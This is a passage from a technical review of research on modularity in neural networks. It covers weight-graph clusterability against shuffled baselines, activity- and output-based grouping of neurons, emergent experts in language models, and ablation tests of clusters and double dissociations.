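The statistical significance of the difference between a network and its shuffled copies doesn't show how large that difference is. ResNet-50 scores about 60 standard deviations below its copies, but the difference is only half a percentage point of connection weight. ResNet-18 scores just two standard deviations below its copies, with a difference of five points. ResNet-50's Z-score is large because its copies all score almost the same, so even a trivial difference amounts to many standard deviations. The difference in percentage points is therefore a better guide to whether a network has separate parts.

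The low absolute scores of ResNet-50 and Inception-V3 are also weak evidence that training produced modules, since their shuffled copies score almost as low. Filan and colleagues attribute Inception-V3's score to the parallel branches in its architecture. For ResNet-50, depth probably explains much of it. Suppose a chain of layers has the same total weight between each pair of neighbours and is divided into blocks of b consecutive layers. A block in the middle has b − 1 sets of connections inside it, which count twice in its volume, and two that lead out. Its volume is therefore 2b sets, and it loses 1/b of its weight. ResNet-50 has 49 convolutional layers in sequence, so twelve blocks of about four layers would each lose roughly a quarter of their weight, not far from the 34 percent observed. VGG-16 has only 13 convolutional layers, too few for such blocks, and its groups lose nearly twice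 as much.

### What makes trained networks more clusterable

The many thousands of small weight updates made during training might produce groups regardless of what the network learns. Filan and colleagues tested this by training MLPs on images of random pixels with random labels. With 60,000 such images, the MLPs learned nothing and got about 10 percent of the training labels right, which is chance. Their n-cuts before pruning averaged 10.29, within the range of untrained networks. After pruning, their n-cuts were 9.34, compared with 9.33 for their shuffled copies. Training for 1,000 rounds instead of 20 made no difference.

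With only 3,000 random images and longer training, the networks without dropout memorized every label. After pruning, all ten were more clusterable than all their copies, scoring 8.75 against the copies' 9.15. With dropout, memorization mostly failed, and six of ten networks scored below all their copies. A network therefore has to fit its data, not just undergo training updates, to become more clusterable than its copies.

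The memorization result also weakens the case for reading relative clusterability as a division of labour. Random labels create no meaningful subtasks, such as recognizing strokes or shapes, that could be divided among groups of neurons. Yet the gap between networks trained on random labels and their shuffled copies was 0.41, larger than the 0.30 for plain pruned networks trained on real digits.

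Pruning might also have created the effect by leaving a set of connections that divides well regardless of their weights. To check, Filan and colleagues shuffled only the weights that survived pruning and left the zeros in place. These copies were easier to divide than copies in which the zeros were shuffled too, especially for networks trained with dropout, so which connections survive contributes to the effect. But the trained networks were even easier to divide, so the sizes of the surviving weights also matter. This control partly addresses the objection about unequal neurons, because each neuron keeps its original number of connections.

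#### Tasks with separable parts

If clusterability reflects independent computations, it should be higher in networks trained on a task that contains them. Filan and colleagues tested this with inputs made of two narrow images side by side. In one version, both images belonged to the same class, and that class was the correct answer. In the other, the images belonged to random classes, and the answer was the last digit of the sum of the two class numbers, as in the imaginary adder from the first section. The adding task should favor processing the two halves separately and then combining the results.

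In pruned networks trained on digits, the gap in n-cut between the networks and their shuffled copies was 0.72 for the adding task (8.46 against 9.18) and 0.11 for the matching task (8.92 against 9.04). With clothing, the gaps were closer, at 0.41 and 0.35, and the networks trained on the matching task had the lower n-cut. Independent content therefore increased relative clusterability with both digits and clothing, but increased absolute clusterability only with digits. The tasks also differed in difficulty, with networks reaching about 99 percent accuracy on matching digits and 92 percent on adding them, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of independence from the effect of difficulty.

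A version for convolutional networks put the two images in separate input channels, like two colours of one picture. The adding task again made the networks somewhat more clusterable, but before pruning few scored below all their shuffled copies, and after pruning none did.

The task with 512 outputs gave a much larger effect. The network received two numbers, x and y, and had to compute 512 polynomials built from the same eight terms, such as x² and xy². Each term appears in half the polynomials, so it would be efficient to compute each term once and add up the results. Pruned networks without a penalty had an n-cut of 8.01, compared with 9.30 for their shuffled copies. The result fits the idea that separate terms lead to separate groups, although the n-cut does not show whether any group computes a term.

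Filan and colleagues had originally expected that different regions of a network would handle different types of input. They tested this by mixing digits with images of vertical lines, which the network had to count. Specialized regions should have given networks trained on the mixture a lower n-cut than networks trained on either collection alone. Instead the mixture fell in between:

| Training data (pruned, no dropout) | N-cut |
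|---|---|
| Digits only | 8.88 |
| Lines only | 7.36 |
| Both, sharing all ten labels | 7.96 |
| Both, with separate labels for each | 8.26 |

Giving lines and digits separate labels made the network harder to divide, the opposite of what we would expect if it had developed specialized regions. Filan and colleagues caution that the line images are artificial, and the comparison uses absolute n-cuts rather than shuffled copies. Still, this result and the memorization result don't fit any simple rule for predicting which data will produce a clusterable network. The thesis draws the same conclusion.

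### Transformers and language models

Researchers have since found clearly non-random structure in the weights of language models, but they used different graphs and controls, so the numbers for image classifiers do not carry over directly. The main obstacle is that transformer components add their outputs to a shared vector, the residual stream, from which every later component takes its input, instead of connecting to the next layer through a single weight matrix. The n-cut graph of an MLP therefore exists only within one block at a time, and *Sparse but Not Simpler* applied it that way to a vision transformer.

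*The Communication Map of a Transformer* gets around this by calculating how closely the directions in which one component writes to the residual stream match the directions from which another reads. If W is the writer's matrix and R the reader's, the strength of the connection is

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. C runs from 0, for no overlap, to 1. The control is a random rotation of one side, which keeps the strengths of the directions but randomizes where they point. It plays much the same role as shuffling the weights.

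Across seven language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, between 70 and 89 percent of attention-head pairs were more than two standard deviations from chance. Some overlapped much more than chance and others much less. In untrained models, only 2 to 3 percent of pairs were that far from chance in either direction. Most connections between individual MLP neurons were near chance, but GPT-2 had 140,927 pairs (about one in 4,400) with a C of at least 0.2, where chance predicts 14.

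These tests show that training aligns particular pairs of components, but not that the whole graph divides into groups better than a random graph with equally many edges. The shuffled copies of an image classifier test for that. The five communities of heads found in GPT-2 are not simply a split between early and late layers, since each spans at least eight of the model's 12 layers. Because the map uses only weights, it shows which components could communicate, not how much they do on real text.

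Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman (2024), in *Modularity in Transformers*, divided the neurons in each MLP layer of the language model Mistral 7B into 128 equal groups with similar incoming weights. Neurons that were especially active on one kind of text fell into fewer groups than in a randomly initialized model, particularly in the early and late layers. They found a similar pattern in the early layers of a vision transformer. Their control was a single random model, whose weights are distributed differently from the trained model's, so the comparison is a weaker test than shuffling. Grouping neurons by incoming weights also does not show that the groups are weakly connected to each other.

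The closest result to a whole-graph comparison comes from *The Dragon Hatchling* (2025), which describes a language model whose weights can be multiplied out into a direct graph between neurons, and measures the modularity of that graph with 8,192 neurons. The score stayed almost constant as the analysis included weaker connections, up to more than a million of them, while the scores of random graphs and of random matrices with a similar structure quickly dropped to zero. This gap is much larger than any between an ordinary image classifier and its shuffled copies, but the baselines were not shuffles of the model's own weights, and the model's design differs from that of a standard transformer.

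Some of the newest work on standard language models no longer relies on weights to define the graph. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) uses ten million prompts to find neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that repeatedly influence the same predictions, and connects them.

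## Grouping neurons by their activity and by their effect on the output

Weights alone do not show what a connection is for or how much the network uses it. Researchers can learn more about function by running the network on data and grouping neurons that behave alike, whatever their connections. *Clustering units in neural networks* (Lange, Rolnick and Kording, 2022) adds that distinct functions may be heavily connected because they often have to share information. For example, knowing what an object is helps to locate it.

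### Upstream and downstream similarity

Grouping neurons by function requires a measure of how similar two neurons are. Two neurons are similar upstream if they respond to the input in similar ways, and similar downstream if they affect the output in similar ways. In a network that recognizes digits, two neurons that both activate on a horizontal bar at the top of the image are similar upstream, but they differ downstream if one raises the score for 5 and the other raises the score for 7. A neuron that detects a loop and one that detects a straight tail differ upstream, but they are similar downstream if both raise the score for 9.

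Lange and colleagues tested two measures of each kind. The simplest upstream measure is covariance. If hᵢ(xₖ) is the activation of neuron i on input k, h̄ᵢ is its average activation, and there are K inputs, then

S(i, j) = | Σₖ (hᵢ(xₖ) − h̄ᵢ)(hⱼ(xₖ) − h̄ⱼ) | / (K − 1)

Two neurons score high if they rise and fall together, or if one regularly rises when the other falls. The other upstream measure, input sensitivity, compares gradients. The gradient ∇hᵢ lists how much neuron i would respond to a slight change in each pixel:

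S(i, j) = | Σₖ ∇hᵢ(xₖ) · ∇hⱼ(xₖ) | / K

Output sensitivity is the downstream counterpart. It compares how much each output y_c would change if neuron i or neuron j became slightly more active:

S(i, j) = | Σₖ Σ_c (∂y_c/∂hᵢ)(∂y_c/∂hⱼ) | / K

The last measure uses the loss L, and follows an older proposal that a part has a local function if its effect on the system does not depend on anything outside the part:

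S(i, j) = | Σₖ ∂²L/∂hᵢ∂hⱼ | / K

This second derivative measures how much neuron i's effect on the loss depends on neuron j's activation. Each of the four measures also has a normalized version, making eight in all. The normalized version divides S(i, j) by √(S(i, i) S(j, j)) so that a few highly variable neurons do not dominate.

The shuffled copy of the six-neuron network shows how input and output sensitivity can differ. Suppose all its weights are positive and both hidden neurons are active. The inputs reach h₁ with weights 3 and 1, and h₂ with weights 1 and 3, so their normalized input sensitivity is (3 × 1 + 1 × 3)/10 = 0.6. But h₁ affects both outputs with weight 3, and h₂ both with weight 1, so their effects differ only in size and their normalized output sensitivity is 1.

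Lange and colleagues found groups by treating the similarities between neurons in a layer as the edges of a graph and searching for the partition with the highest Q, Newman and Girvan's modularity score. The search starts from a spectral solution, then repeatedly picks a neuron at random and reconsiders its group, sometimes accepting a slightly worse score to find a better one later. It also determines the number of groups. Lange and colleagues caution that Q's chance baseline comes from graphs with randomly placed edges and may not suit similarities between neurons.

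### What dropout does to the groups

Lange and colleagues trained more than 300 MLPs on MNIST. Most had two hidden layers of 64 neurons, while others had 256 neurons per layer or five hidden layers. Each network had an L1 penalty, an L2 penalty or dropout as its main form of regularization, at one of several strengths. They excluded networks that classified fewer than 80 percent of new digits correctly from the analysis, and included 100 untrained networks of each shape for comparison.

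The results contradicted all four of their predictions to some degree. They had expected dropout to lower Q by spreading each function over many neurons, but it raised Q more than either penalty did, especially on the upstream measures. They had expected the L2 penalty to have little effect and the L1 penalty to raise Q, but both raised it modestly. They had also expected all eight measures to behave alike, but the measures differed. Dropout's advantage was much smaller in the wider networks.

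Dropout barely changed the number of groups, but it made the neurons within each group near-copies of one another, perhaps so that one can supply the information when dropout turns off another. Lange and colleagues suggest that this may explain why dropout also made networks easier to divide by their weights in Filan and colleagues' experiments. If so, part of that effect reflects redundancy rather than a finer division of labour.

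### Correlated inputs

Neurons can activate together because the inputs are correlated, even if the network has not organized them into a module. In the six-neuron network, h₁ computes 3x₁ + x₂ and h₂ computes x₁ + 3x₂ as long as both are active. If x₁ and x₂ vary equally and have a correlation of ρ, the correlation between the two neurons is

(6 + 10ρ)/(10 + 6ρ)

This is 0.6 when the inputs are independent and rises to 0.95 when the correlation between them is 0.8, although the weights are the same. Input sensitivity stays at 0.6 because it is computed for each pixel separately.

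The MNIST results show signs of this problem. The search mostly found between two and six groups in both trained and untrained networks, so Lange and colleagues attribute the number to the dataset more than to training. Any graph based on correlated activity has the same problem, including one that Hod and colleagues used. Comparing trained networks with untrained ones helps but does not remove the problem, because training can make neurons respond more strongly to correlations that were already in the data.

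### Where the two kinds of grouping disagree

The study's main result is that upstream and downstream measures group neurons differently. For every layer of every network, Lange and colleagues compared the groups that the eight measures produced, using a score that is high when one grouping predicts the other. The four upstream measures produced largely similar groups, as did the four downstream measures, but the upstream groups had little in common with the downstream groups. Normalizing the measures made little difference, and the pattern also held in the wider and deeper networks.

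Two partitions can differ and still score almost equally well, in which case their disagreement would mean little. To check for this, Lange and colleagues took the groups from one measure, calculated their Q with the similarities from another, and then swapped the two measures. The split between the families remained.

Training strengthened agreement among the upstream measures, but much of the agreement among the downstream measures was already present in untrained networks. Training also slightly increased agreement between the two families. Handwritten digits may not have a natural modular solution, and Lange and colleagues think the families could agree better in larger networks with more structured tasks. In these networks, however, similar activity was a poor predictor of similar effects on the output. Studies that compare tasks in language models by estimating each neuron's contribution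 to the answer therefore measure something different from studies of which neurons activate.

### Neurons that vary in the same tasks

Activity is more informative about subtasks when one network performs many tasks with the same inputs. In *Task representations in neural networks trained to perform many cognitive tasks* (2019), Yang, Joglekar and colleagues trained each of their recurrent networks on 20 tasks involving working memory, decision-making, categorization and inhibitory control. The hidden neurons in a recurrent network send signals to one another repeatedly over time, so the network can retain information about earlier inputs. *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions* (2026) reuses the architecture and describes it as having 256 recurrent neurons. The network receives a fixation signal and two stimuli, each stimulus through a ring of 32 inputs,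 and responds through another fixation signal and a ring of 32 outputs.

Neurons can be grouped by their task variance, which is how much a neuron's activity varies between the trials of one task. A neuron that responds identically to every stimulus cannot help to distinguish stimuli. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* (2026) measures task variance in networks trained on five tasks. It divides each neuron's five variances by the largest of them, so a neuron with variances of 4, 2, 0, 0 and 0 has the profile (1, 0.5, 0, 0, 0). The k-means algorithm then groups neurons with similar profiles. The paper uses the number of groups that gives the best silhouette score, which compares a neuron's distance to its own group with its distance to the nearest other group.

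Yang and colleagues found groups of neurons specialized for different cognitive processes. The five-task networks consistently had one group that was active in every task, which looks like a reusable component, and others whose activity varied strongly in only one or two tasks, which look like specialists.

A task can also contain several computations. For example, when a stimulus disappears, the network has to switch from processing it to remembering it. *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* (2024) therefore divides 15 tasks into periods and measures each neuron's variance in each period. This can reveal a group of neurons that serves memory in many tasks.

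The tasks share their inputs, so differences between groups are less likely to come from the stimuli alone, although they still can if one task uses only one of the two rings. Dividing by the largest variance is another weakness, because a neuron whose activity hardly varies in any task still gets a 1 for the task in which it varies most, just like a neuron whose activity varies a lot. Task variance also does not directly measure whether the output depends on the neuron.

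### Experts in the MLP layers of language models

In language models, researchers have mostly grouped neurons that activate together. *MoEfication* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2021) starts from the observation that few MLP neurons activate on any one input. In a 700-million-parameter version of Google's T5 language model, 90 percent of inputs activated fewer than 5 percent of these neurons. In an untrained model, about half of the neurons activate.

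They divided each MLP layer into equal groups of 32 neurons, which they called experts, and added a router that selects a few of them for each input, as in a mixture-of-experts model. The weights do not change, and with every expert switched on the model behaves exactly as before. One way to form the experts is to build a graph in which the edge between neurons n and m is

co-activation(n, m) = Σₓ hₙ(x) hₘ(x)

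where the sum covers the inputs on which both neurons are active. An algorithm then looks for equal groups with strong edges inside them. The alternative is to group neurons with similar incoming weights, as Pochinkov and colleagues later did in Mistral 7B.

The models kept over 95 percent of their performance when using 10 to 30 percent of their MLP parameters for each input. But this is mostly evidence of sparse activity, since random groups of neurons did nearly as well when the groups for each input were selected well. The table shows the 700-million-parameter model's accuracy on MNLI with 20 percent of its neurons in use. The MNLI task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The intact model scored 89.5 percent, and guessing would give about 33 percent.

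| How neurons were grouped | Ideal selection | Trained router | One neuron as guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 87.3 | 84.1 | 36.3 |
| By incoming weights | 88.8 | 87.5 | 36.4 |
| By co-activation | 89.1 | 87.5 | 68.5 |

Ideal selection picks the experts with the most total activation, which requires running the whole layer first. With this selection, even random groups lost only about two points, so the last column is better evidence for the groups. There, the router scores each expert by how well the weights of one randomly chosen neuron in it match the input. This works only if that neuron's activity predicts the activity of the others in its expert well, and it worked far better for the co-activation groups.

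The experts also differed in how often the router used them. In a small T5 model classifying the sentiment of sentences, it used some experts for more than 80 percent of inputs and others for less than 10 percent. The inputs for a rarely used expert were similar to one another, while those for a commonly used expert varied much more.

#### Do the experts have distinct functions?

In *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested what such groups respond to. They divided each layer of T5 into 16 experts and compared T5 with Switch Transformer, a similar model with built-in experts. Of their 576 yes-or-no problems, 529 were about which of two senses a word had, 39 were about whether a stated fact was true, and eight came from standard language tasks such as judging sentiment.

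For each problem, they selected the 1 percent of neurons in a layer whose activations best predicted the answer. They called an expert functional for a kind of problem if it contained more of these neurons than expected by chance, at a significance level of 0.001. The table gives the share of T5's experts that were functional.

| Model and grouping | Word senses | Facts | Language tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
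| Untrained, random groups | 1.6% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Trained, random groups | 25.2% | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| Trained, experts | 33.8% | 21.4% | 12.0% |

A quarter of the random groups passed the test for word senses because the test treats the 529 problems as independent, which they are not. A neuron that responds to talk of money could help with many pairs of senses, and whichever group contains it gets credit for all of them. Random groups in the trained model are therefore the right baseline. Compared with them, the experts have a modest advantage for word senses and a clear one for facts and language tasks. Switch Transformer showed the same pattern.

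Zhang, Zeng and colleagues also added noise to the T5 experts that best predicted the answers on four datasets. For this test, they used smaller experts and disturbed only the last four layers. Disturbing 10 percent of the experts in those layers, about 3 percent of all experts in the model, cut average accuracy by nearly 30 percent and left the model close to guessing. Once the disturbed share exceeded 6 percent, adding noise to the same number of neurons chosen individually for how well they predicted the answers reduced accuracy less. The neurons in an expert therefore seem to work together. But accuracy also fell on five datasets not used to choose the experts, so the experiment does not show that different tasks depend on different experts.

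The evidence from Switch Transformer is weaker. After brief fine-tuning, the model averaged 74.5 percent over seven tasks when it could use only functional experts in its last four layers, and 72.8 percent when it could not use them. On a single task, the scores varied by up to four points between runs.

The experts appeared early in training. Their ranking on each problem became stable after about 15 percent of the training steps, compared with 75 percent for individual neurons. Random groups of neurons settled more slowly than the experts, so the experts were not stable early only because an average over many neurons fluctuates less. For T5, the groups came from the end of training, so the analysis could not detect any different groups that existed earlier. Qiu, Huang and Fu (2023), in *Unlocking Emergent Modularity in Large Language Models*, used the groups to fine-tune standard models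 as mixtures of experts without adding any parameters.

### Grouping neurons and prompts together

Both T5 studies divide each layer separately, and the search for functional experts requires a list of functions in advance. In *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) drop both restrictions. Their method divides the MLP neurons of all layers into K groups and simultaneously divides a collection of prompts into K matching groups. Each module consists of a set of neurons Uₖ and the set of prompts Sₖ that activates them, and every neuron and prompt belongs to exactly one module.

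The method first averages the size of each neuron's activation over the words of a prompt, then rescales the results so that every neuron has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across prompts. It looks for the modules F that maximize

L(F) = ξ(F) × B(F)

Here ξ(F) is the average rescaled activation over all pairs of a neuron and a prompt in the same module. B(F) rewards balance:

B(F) = K / Σₖ (1 / (|Uₖ| |Sₖ|))

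where |Uₖ| and |Sₖ| are the numbers of neurons and prompts in module k. With 100 neurons and 100 prompts, two equal modules have a B of 2,500. If one module takes 90 of each and the other 10, B falls to about 198. Starting from an ordinary clustering, the algorithm moves each neuron to the module that raises L most, does the same for each prompt, and repeats both steps until nothing moves.

Yu and colleagues applied this to Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. They used 7,000 prompts from seven categories, including coding, mathematics, translation and writing, and set K by hand to 5, 10, 15 or 20. When they divided the largest model into 10 modules, neurons were on average 0.70 standard deviations more active than usual on their own module's prompts.

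The objective largely determines the sizes of the modules. The largest model has about 530,000 MLP neurons, so ten perfectly equal modules would have a B of about 37 million, and the actual value was 35.9 million. If the model had one large general-purpose part and several small specialized ones, this method would be unlikely to find them. Comparing different values of K doesn't help much either. One programming module at K = 10 became several narrower ones at K = 20, which Yu and colleagues interpret as a hierarchy of functions, but a larger K will usually split large topics into smaller ones.

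#### Tests against other methods

The new method achieved a higher L than five standard clustering methods on all three models and for every K. With 10 modules in the largest model, its L was 25.2 million, against 16.9 million for the best alternative. This is expected, because the other methods do not try to maximize L.

A fairer test reduced each prompt to K numbers, its average activation in each of the K modules, and trained a simple classifier to predict the prompt's category from them. On 1,400 new prompts, using the largest model and logistic regression, the new method reached 60.0 percent accuracy with five modules, compared with 52.5 percent for the best alternative. With 20 modules, the scores were closer, at 81.8 and 79.9 percent. Guessing would give about 14 percent. The comparison did not include random groups, which had performed surprisingly well in T5.

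Correlated inputs matter here too, because programming prompts share brackets, keywords and layout as well as a need for programming skill. Neurons that respond to any of these will activate together, and the classifier can use them to recognize the category. Prompts that pose the same problem in several formats and languages would help separate the skill from the prompts' surface features.

#### Labels written by a language model

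Yu and colleagues named the modules by giving another language model the prompts that activated each module most strongly and asking what those prompts had in common. With five modules, the answers were instructions to adopt a persona or task, short direct queries, text in languages other than English, creative writing, and algorithmic programming problems. At least two of these describe the form or language of a prompt rather than a skill. The short queries may group together partly because the method averages over words, so the opening words have more influence in a short prompt.

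Yu and colleagues report that all the modules correspond to interpretable functions, but this procedure would produce a plausible label for almost any group of neurons. The labelling model was given only the strongest examples, and the request was worded as if they had something in common. A stricter test would use each label to predict which unseen prompts activate the module, and compare its accuracy with that of labels for random groups. Yu and colleagues also did not switch off any module, so it is unknown whether the model needs its "programming" neurons for programming tasks.

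## Testing clusters by removing them and by finding what excites them

Neurons grouped by their connections or activity may still have no distinct function. Hod and colleagues tested such groups in image classifiers by removing each group and measuring the damage, and by searching for a single image that would excite the whole group.

### Clusters and their random counterparts

The groups came from two kinds of graph, the weight graph of Filan and colleagues and a correlation graph, in which the edge between two neurons is the squared Spearman correlation of their activity over a set of images. Spearman correlation ranks the images by how strongly they activate each neuron and compares the two rankings, so it detects when one neuron's activity consistently rises or falls as the other's rises, even if the relationship isn't linear. Squaring it makes negative and positive correlations of the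 same strength count equally. The correlations use each neuron's input to the ReLU, because the size of a negative input may still carry information about the feature the neuron detects. The correlation graph has far more edges than the weight graph, because the weight graph joins only neurons in adjacent layers.

Spectral clustering then divided each graph into 16 groups, or 32 for networks trained on ImageNet. Hod and colleagues clustered the whole network at once and also each layer separately, which gave four partitions per network. Because neurons at different depths tend to represent different things, the researchers split every network-wide group by layer and tested the pieces. The tests therefore can't show whether a group spanning several layers works as a unit.

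Each cluster was compared with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. Without this control, a large cluster could look important only because removing many neurons does more damage than removing a few.

### Importance and coherence

In the ideal modular network described earlier, the whole task needs every subtask, and a single group carries out each one. Removing a group should then hurt performance. Hod and colleagues define the importance of a cluster c as the accuracy lost on test images when they set all weights into and out of its neurons to zero:

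importance(c) = accuracy of the intact network − accuracy without c

The ideal also requires each group to carry out only one subtask. Hod and colleagues call a cluster coherent if its neurons consistently respond to the same features of the input, and they measure this in three ways.

The first is the spread of accuracy losses across classes, meaning the largest loss on any class minus the smallest. If removing a cluster lowers accuracy by 30 percentage points on sevens and doesn't change it on other digits, the spread is 30 points. If removing it lowers accuracy by five points on every digit, the spread is zero.

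For the second measure, an algorithm adjusts the pixels of an artificial image step by step to increase the cluster's activity. This activity is the sum of the absolute values of the neurons' pre-ReLU activations. A high final score means that one image can drive many of the neurons strongly, so they probably process related features.

The third measure feeds that image to the network and computes the entropy of the output:

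H = −Σ_c p_c log p_c

where p_c is the probability the network gives to class c. Entropy is zero when the network is certain of one class and highest when it gives every class the same probability. A low value therefore links the cluster to a particular class.

### Two summaries that can disagree

A cluster and its 19 random groups can be ranked from 1 to 20. Hod and colleagues convert the cluster's rank into a percentile, from 0.025 for first place to 0.975 for last. They combine the percentiles of a network's n clusters into the Fisher statistic:

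F = −(1/n) Σᵢ ln pᵢ

If clusters were no different from random groups, all 20 ranks would be equally likely and F would average 0.98. F reaches its maximum of 3.69 when every cluster ranks first. A cluster that ranks first adds 3.69 to the sum and one that ranks last adds only 0.03, so a few high-ranking clusters can raise F even if most others rank low.

The effect measure compares sizes instead of ranks. If xᵢ is the measurement for cluster i and μᵢ is the average for its random groups, then

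effect = (1/n) Σᵢ 2xᵢ/(xᵢ + μᵢ)

This ranges from 0 to 2, where 1 means no difference. A value of 1.05 means the cluster's measurement is about 10 percent higher than the random average.

Suppose a network has five clusters, and removing a random group costs one point of accuracy on average:

| Cluster | Percentile | −ln p | Accuracy lost (points) | 2x/(x + μ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.025 | 3.69 | 2.0 | 1.33 |
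| B | 0.025 | 3.69 | 2.0 | 1.33 |
| C | 0.875 | 0.13 | 0.3 | 0.46 |
| D | 0.875 | 0.13 | 0.3 | 0.46 |
| E | 0.875 | 0.13 | 0.3 | 0.46 |
| Average | | 1.56 | 0.98 | 0.81 |

The Fisher statistic is well above 0.98 because clusters A and B matter an unusual amount. The effect measure is below 1 because the other three clusters matter less than random groups do. Hod and colleagues count such a result as positive, since the partition includes some specialized clusters.

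The example also shows that the effect measure is biased. Removing one of the five clusters does 0.98 points of damage on average, almost the same as removing a random group, yet the effect is only 0.81. The formula compresses large values more than small ones, so clusters that do uneven amounts of damage score below 1 even when their average matches that of random groups. Values slightly below 1 are therefore weak evidence that clusters matter less than random groups.

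### Important clusters that serve many classes

The table gives Fisher statistics for four kinds of network. The weight clusters come from the whole network at once, and the activity clusters from one layer at a time. The values for the networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 are averages over five networks.

| Network | Clusters from | Importance | Class spread | Image test | Output entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
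| MLP, MNIST | Weights | 2.13 | 0.91 | 1.32 | 0.92 |
| MLP, MNIST | Activity | 1.69 | 1.03 | 1.36 | 1.12 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | Weights | 1.29 | 0.84 | 1.10 | 0.93 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | Activity | 1.46 | 0.92 | 1.05 | 0.98 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | Weights | 1.50 | 2.12 | 1.46 | 0.99 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | Activity | 1.56 | 1.03 | 2.67 | 1.12 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | Weights | 2.54 | 0.49 | 1.72 | 1.19 |
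| VGG-16, ImageNet | Activity | 1.66 | 0.70 | 1.85 | 0.98 |

Importance gave the most consistent result. Across five kinds of network, including ResNet-18, and four partitions of each, 19 of the 20 Fisher statistics were significantly above chance. The highest was 2.54, for the weight clusters of VGG-16. A score like that would arise if about 60 percent of the clusters did more damage when removed than all 19 of their random groups, and the rest behaved like random groups. By chance, only 5 percent would do so.

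The effect measure for those clusters was 1.21, so removing a typical cluster reduced accuracy roughly 1.5 times as much as removing a random group. But VGG-16 was unusual. Only five of the 20 effect measures for importance exceeded 1 by more than two standard errors, and four of them came from this network. In most networks, some clusters mattered a great deal, but the typical cluster did not stand out from a random group.

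The important clusters rarely served a single class. In VGG-16, the weight clusters scored only 0.49 on class spread, with an effect of 0.79. Removing one of them did more damage than removing a random group, but the damage was more even across classes. Removing a cluster that served a family of classes, such as dog breeds, should also have caused uneven damage, so the low score is evidence against that kind of specialization too.

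The exception was VGG trained on CIFAR-10, where the network-wide weight clusters scored 2.12 on class spread. Their effect measure was 0.41, so the two measures disagreed, as in the invented example. A few clusters affected some classes much more than others, but the typical cluster had a far narrower spread than random groups.

On the image test, which covered VGG-19 instead of ResNet-18, 15 of 20 Fisher statistics were significantly above chance. The activity clusters of VGG on CIFAR-10 reached 2.67, and one image could excite a typical cluster about twice as strongly as a random group. This result is partly circular, because the clustering grouped those neurons for responding to the same images. The weight clusters are better evidence because they were built without images. In VGG-16 and VGG-19 they scored between 1.72 and 2.23, although the image for a typical cluster excited it only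 about 10 to 20 percent more strongly than the image for a random group excited that group.

Output entropy showed almost no effect, with no score above 1.23. The image that best excited a cluster usually did not make the network more certain of a class. Together with the class spreads, this suggests that clusters process features shared by many classes.

Another experiment suggests what such a feature can be. Hod and colleagues trained MLPs to add two digits shown side by side, as the imaginary adder does, and calculated which pixels each first-layer cluster responded to. Almost every cluster responded mainly to one half of the picture, while random groups were less selective. This matches the adder's left and right groups in the first layer, although responding to one side is much less than recognizing the digit there.

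#### Are the clusters just copies?

Clustering tends to group redundant neurons, and a group of near-copies would pass the image test without performing any interesting subtask. Hod and colleagues argue that redundancy cannot fully explain the results, because clustering by activity should find copies more easily than clustering by weights, yet it did no better overall. This argument is weakest for VGG on CIFAR-10, where the activity clusters scored 2.34 and 2.67 on the image test and the weight clusters scored 1.46 and 1.00. These networks also used dropout, which Lange and colleagues found to produce near-copies.

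Hod and colleagues also trained this VGG without dropout or a weight penalty, which should reduce redundancy. The Fisher statistics for importance rose slightly for activity clusters and fell slightly for weight clusters, but all four effect measures rose. Important clusters therefore do not depend on dropout.

*Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Casper, Hod and colleagues, 2022), a later version of the work, concludes that image classifiers are often "highly clusterable and locally specialized". The removal tests support local specialization in the sense that some clusters stand out. The claim that they are "highly clusterable" is harder to reconcile with the small differences between large classifiers and their shuffled copies.

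### Double dissociation

A cluster's importance does not reveal its function, and comparing two tasks can also mislead. If removing group A harms face recognition but not object recognition, A may specialize in faces, or face recognition may be harder, so that any damage shows up there first. A double dissociation, in which removing another group B harms object recognition but not face recognition, rules out the second explanation, because face recognition would have to be both more and less fragile than object recognition.

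Faces and objects are a natural pair to test, since the human brain has regions specialized for faces. Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022), in *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, found that networks trained on only one of the two were poor at recognizing the other. Networks trained on both developed separate systems for the two tasks, although nothing in the design required them to. Other visual categories also separated, to varying degrees.

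This is consistent with the weak class-specificity in Hod and colleagues' results. The features that distinguish one face from another are evidently of little use for recognizing objects, whereas the classes in one image dataset can share most of their features, so there is more reason for a network to separate tasks than classes.

*Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* (2024) reports the effects of silencing face-selective neurons in a network trained without category labels. Under one criterion, neurons counted as face-selective if they responded at least twice as strongly to faces as to other images. The more strongly a category of images activated these neurons, the more silencing them impaired recognition of that category, with a correlation of −0.61. The correlation was still −0.54 when only the most face-selective 1 percent of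 neurons in each layer were silenced.

Silencing the face-selective neurons in the first five layers also greatly reduced the sixth layer's response to faces relative to other categories. This suggests that similarly tuned neurons in different layers form a connected pathway. Hod and colleagues could not test this because each of their clusters was confined to a single layer.

#### Dissociations without modules

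Even a double dissociation does not prove that a network has separate modules. *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (Plaut, 1995) gives a counterexample, which *Commentary on Thomas* explains. Plaut trained a network with feed-forward and recurrent connections to go from a word's spelling to its meaning. Concrete words had more features of meaning than abstract words, so they made better use of the recurrent connections and depended less on the feed-forward ones. Damaging the feed-forward connections hurt abstract words more, and damaging the recurrent ones hurt concrete words more. But both kinds of word used both sets of connections, and random damage to either set could produce either deficit.

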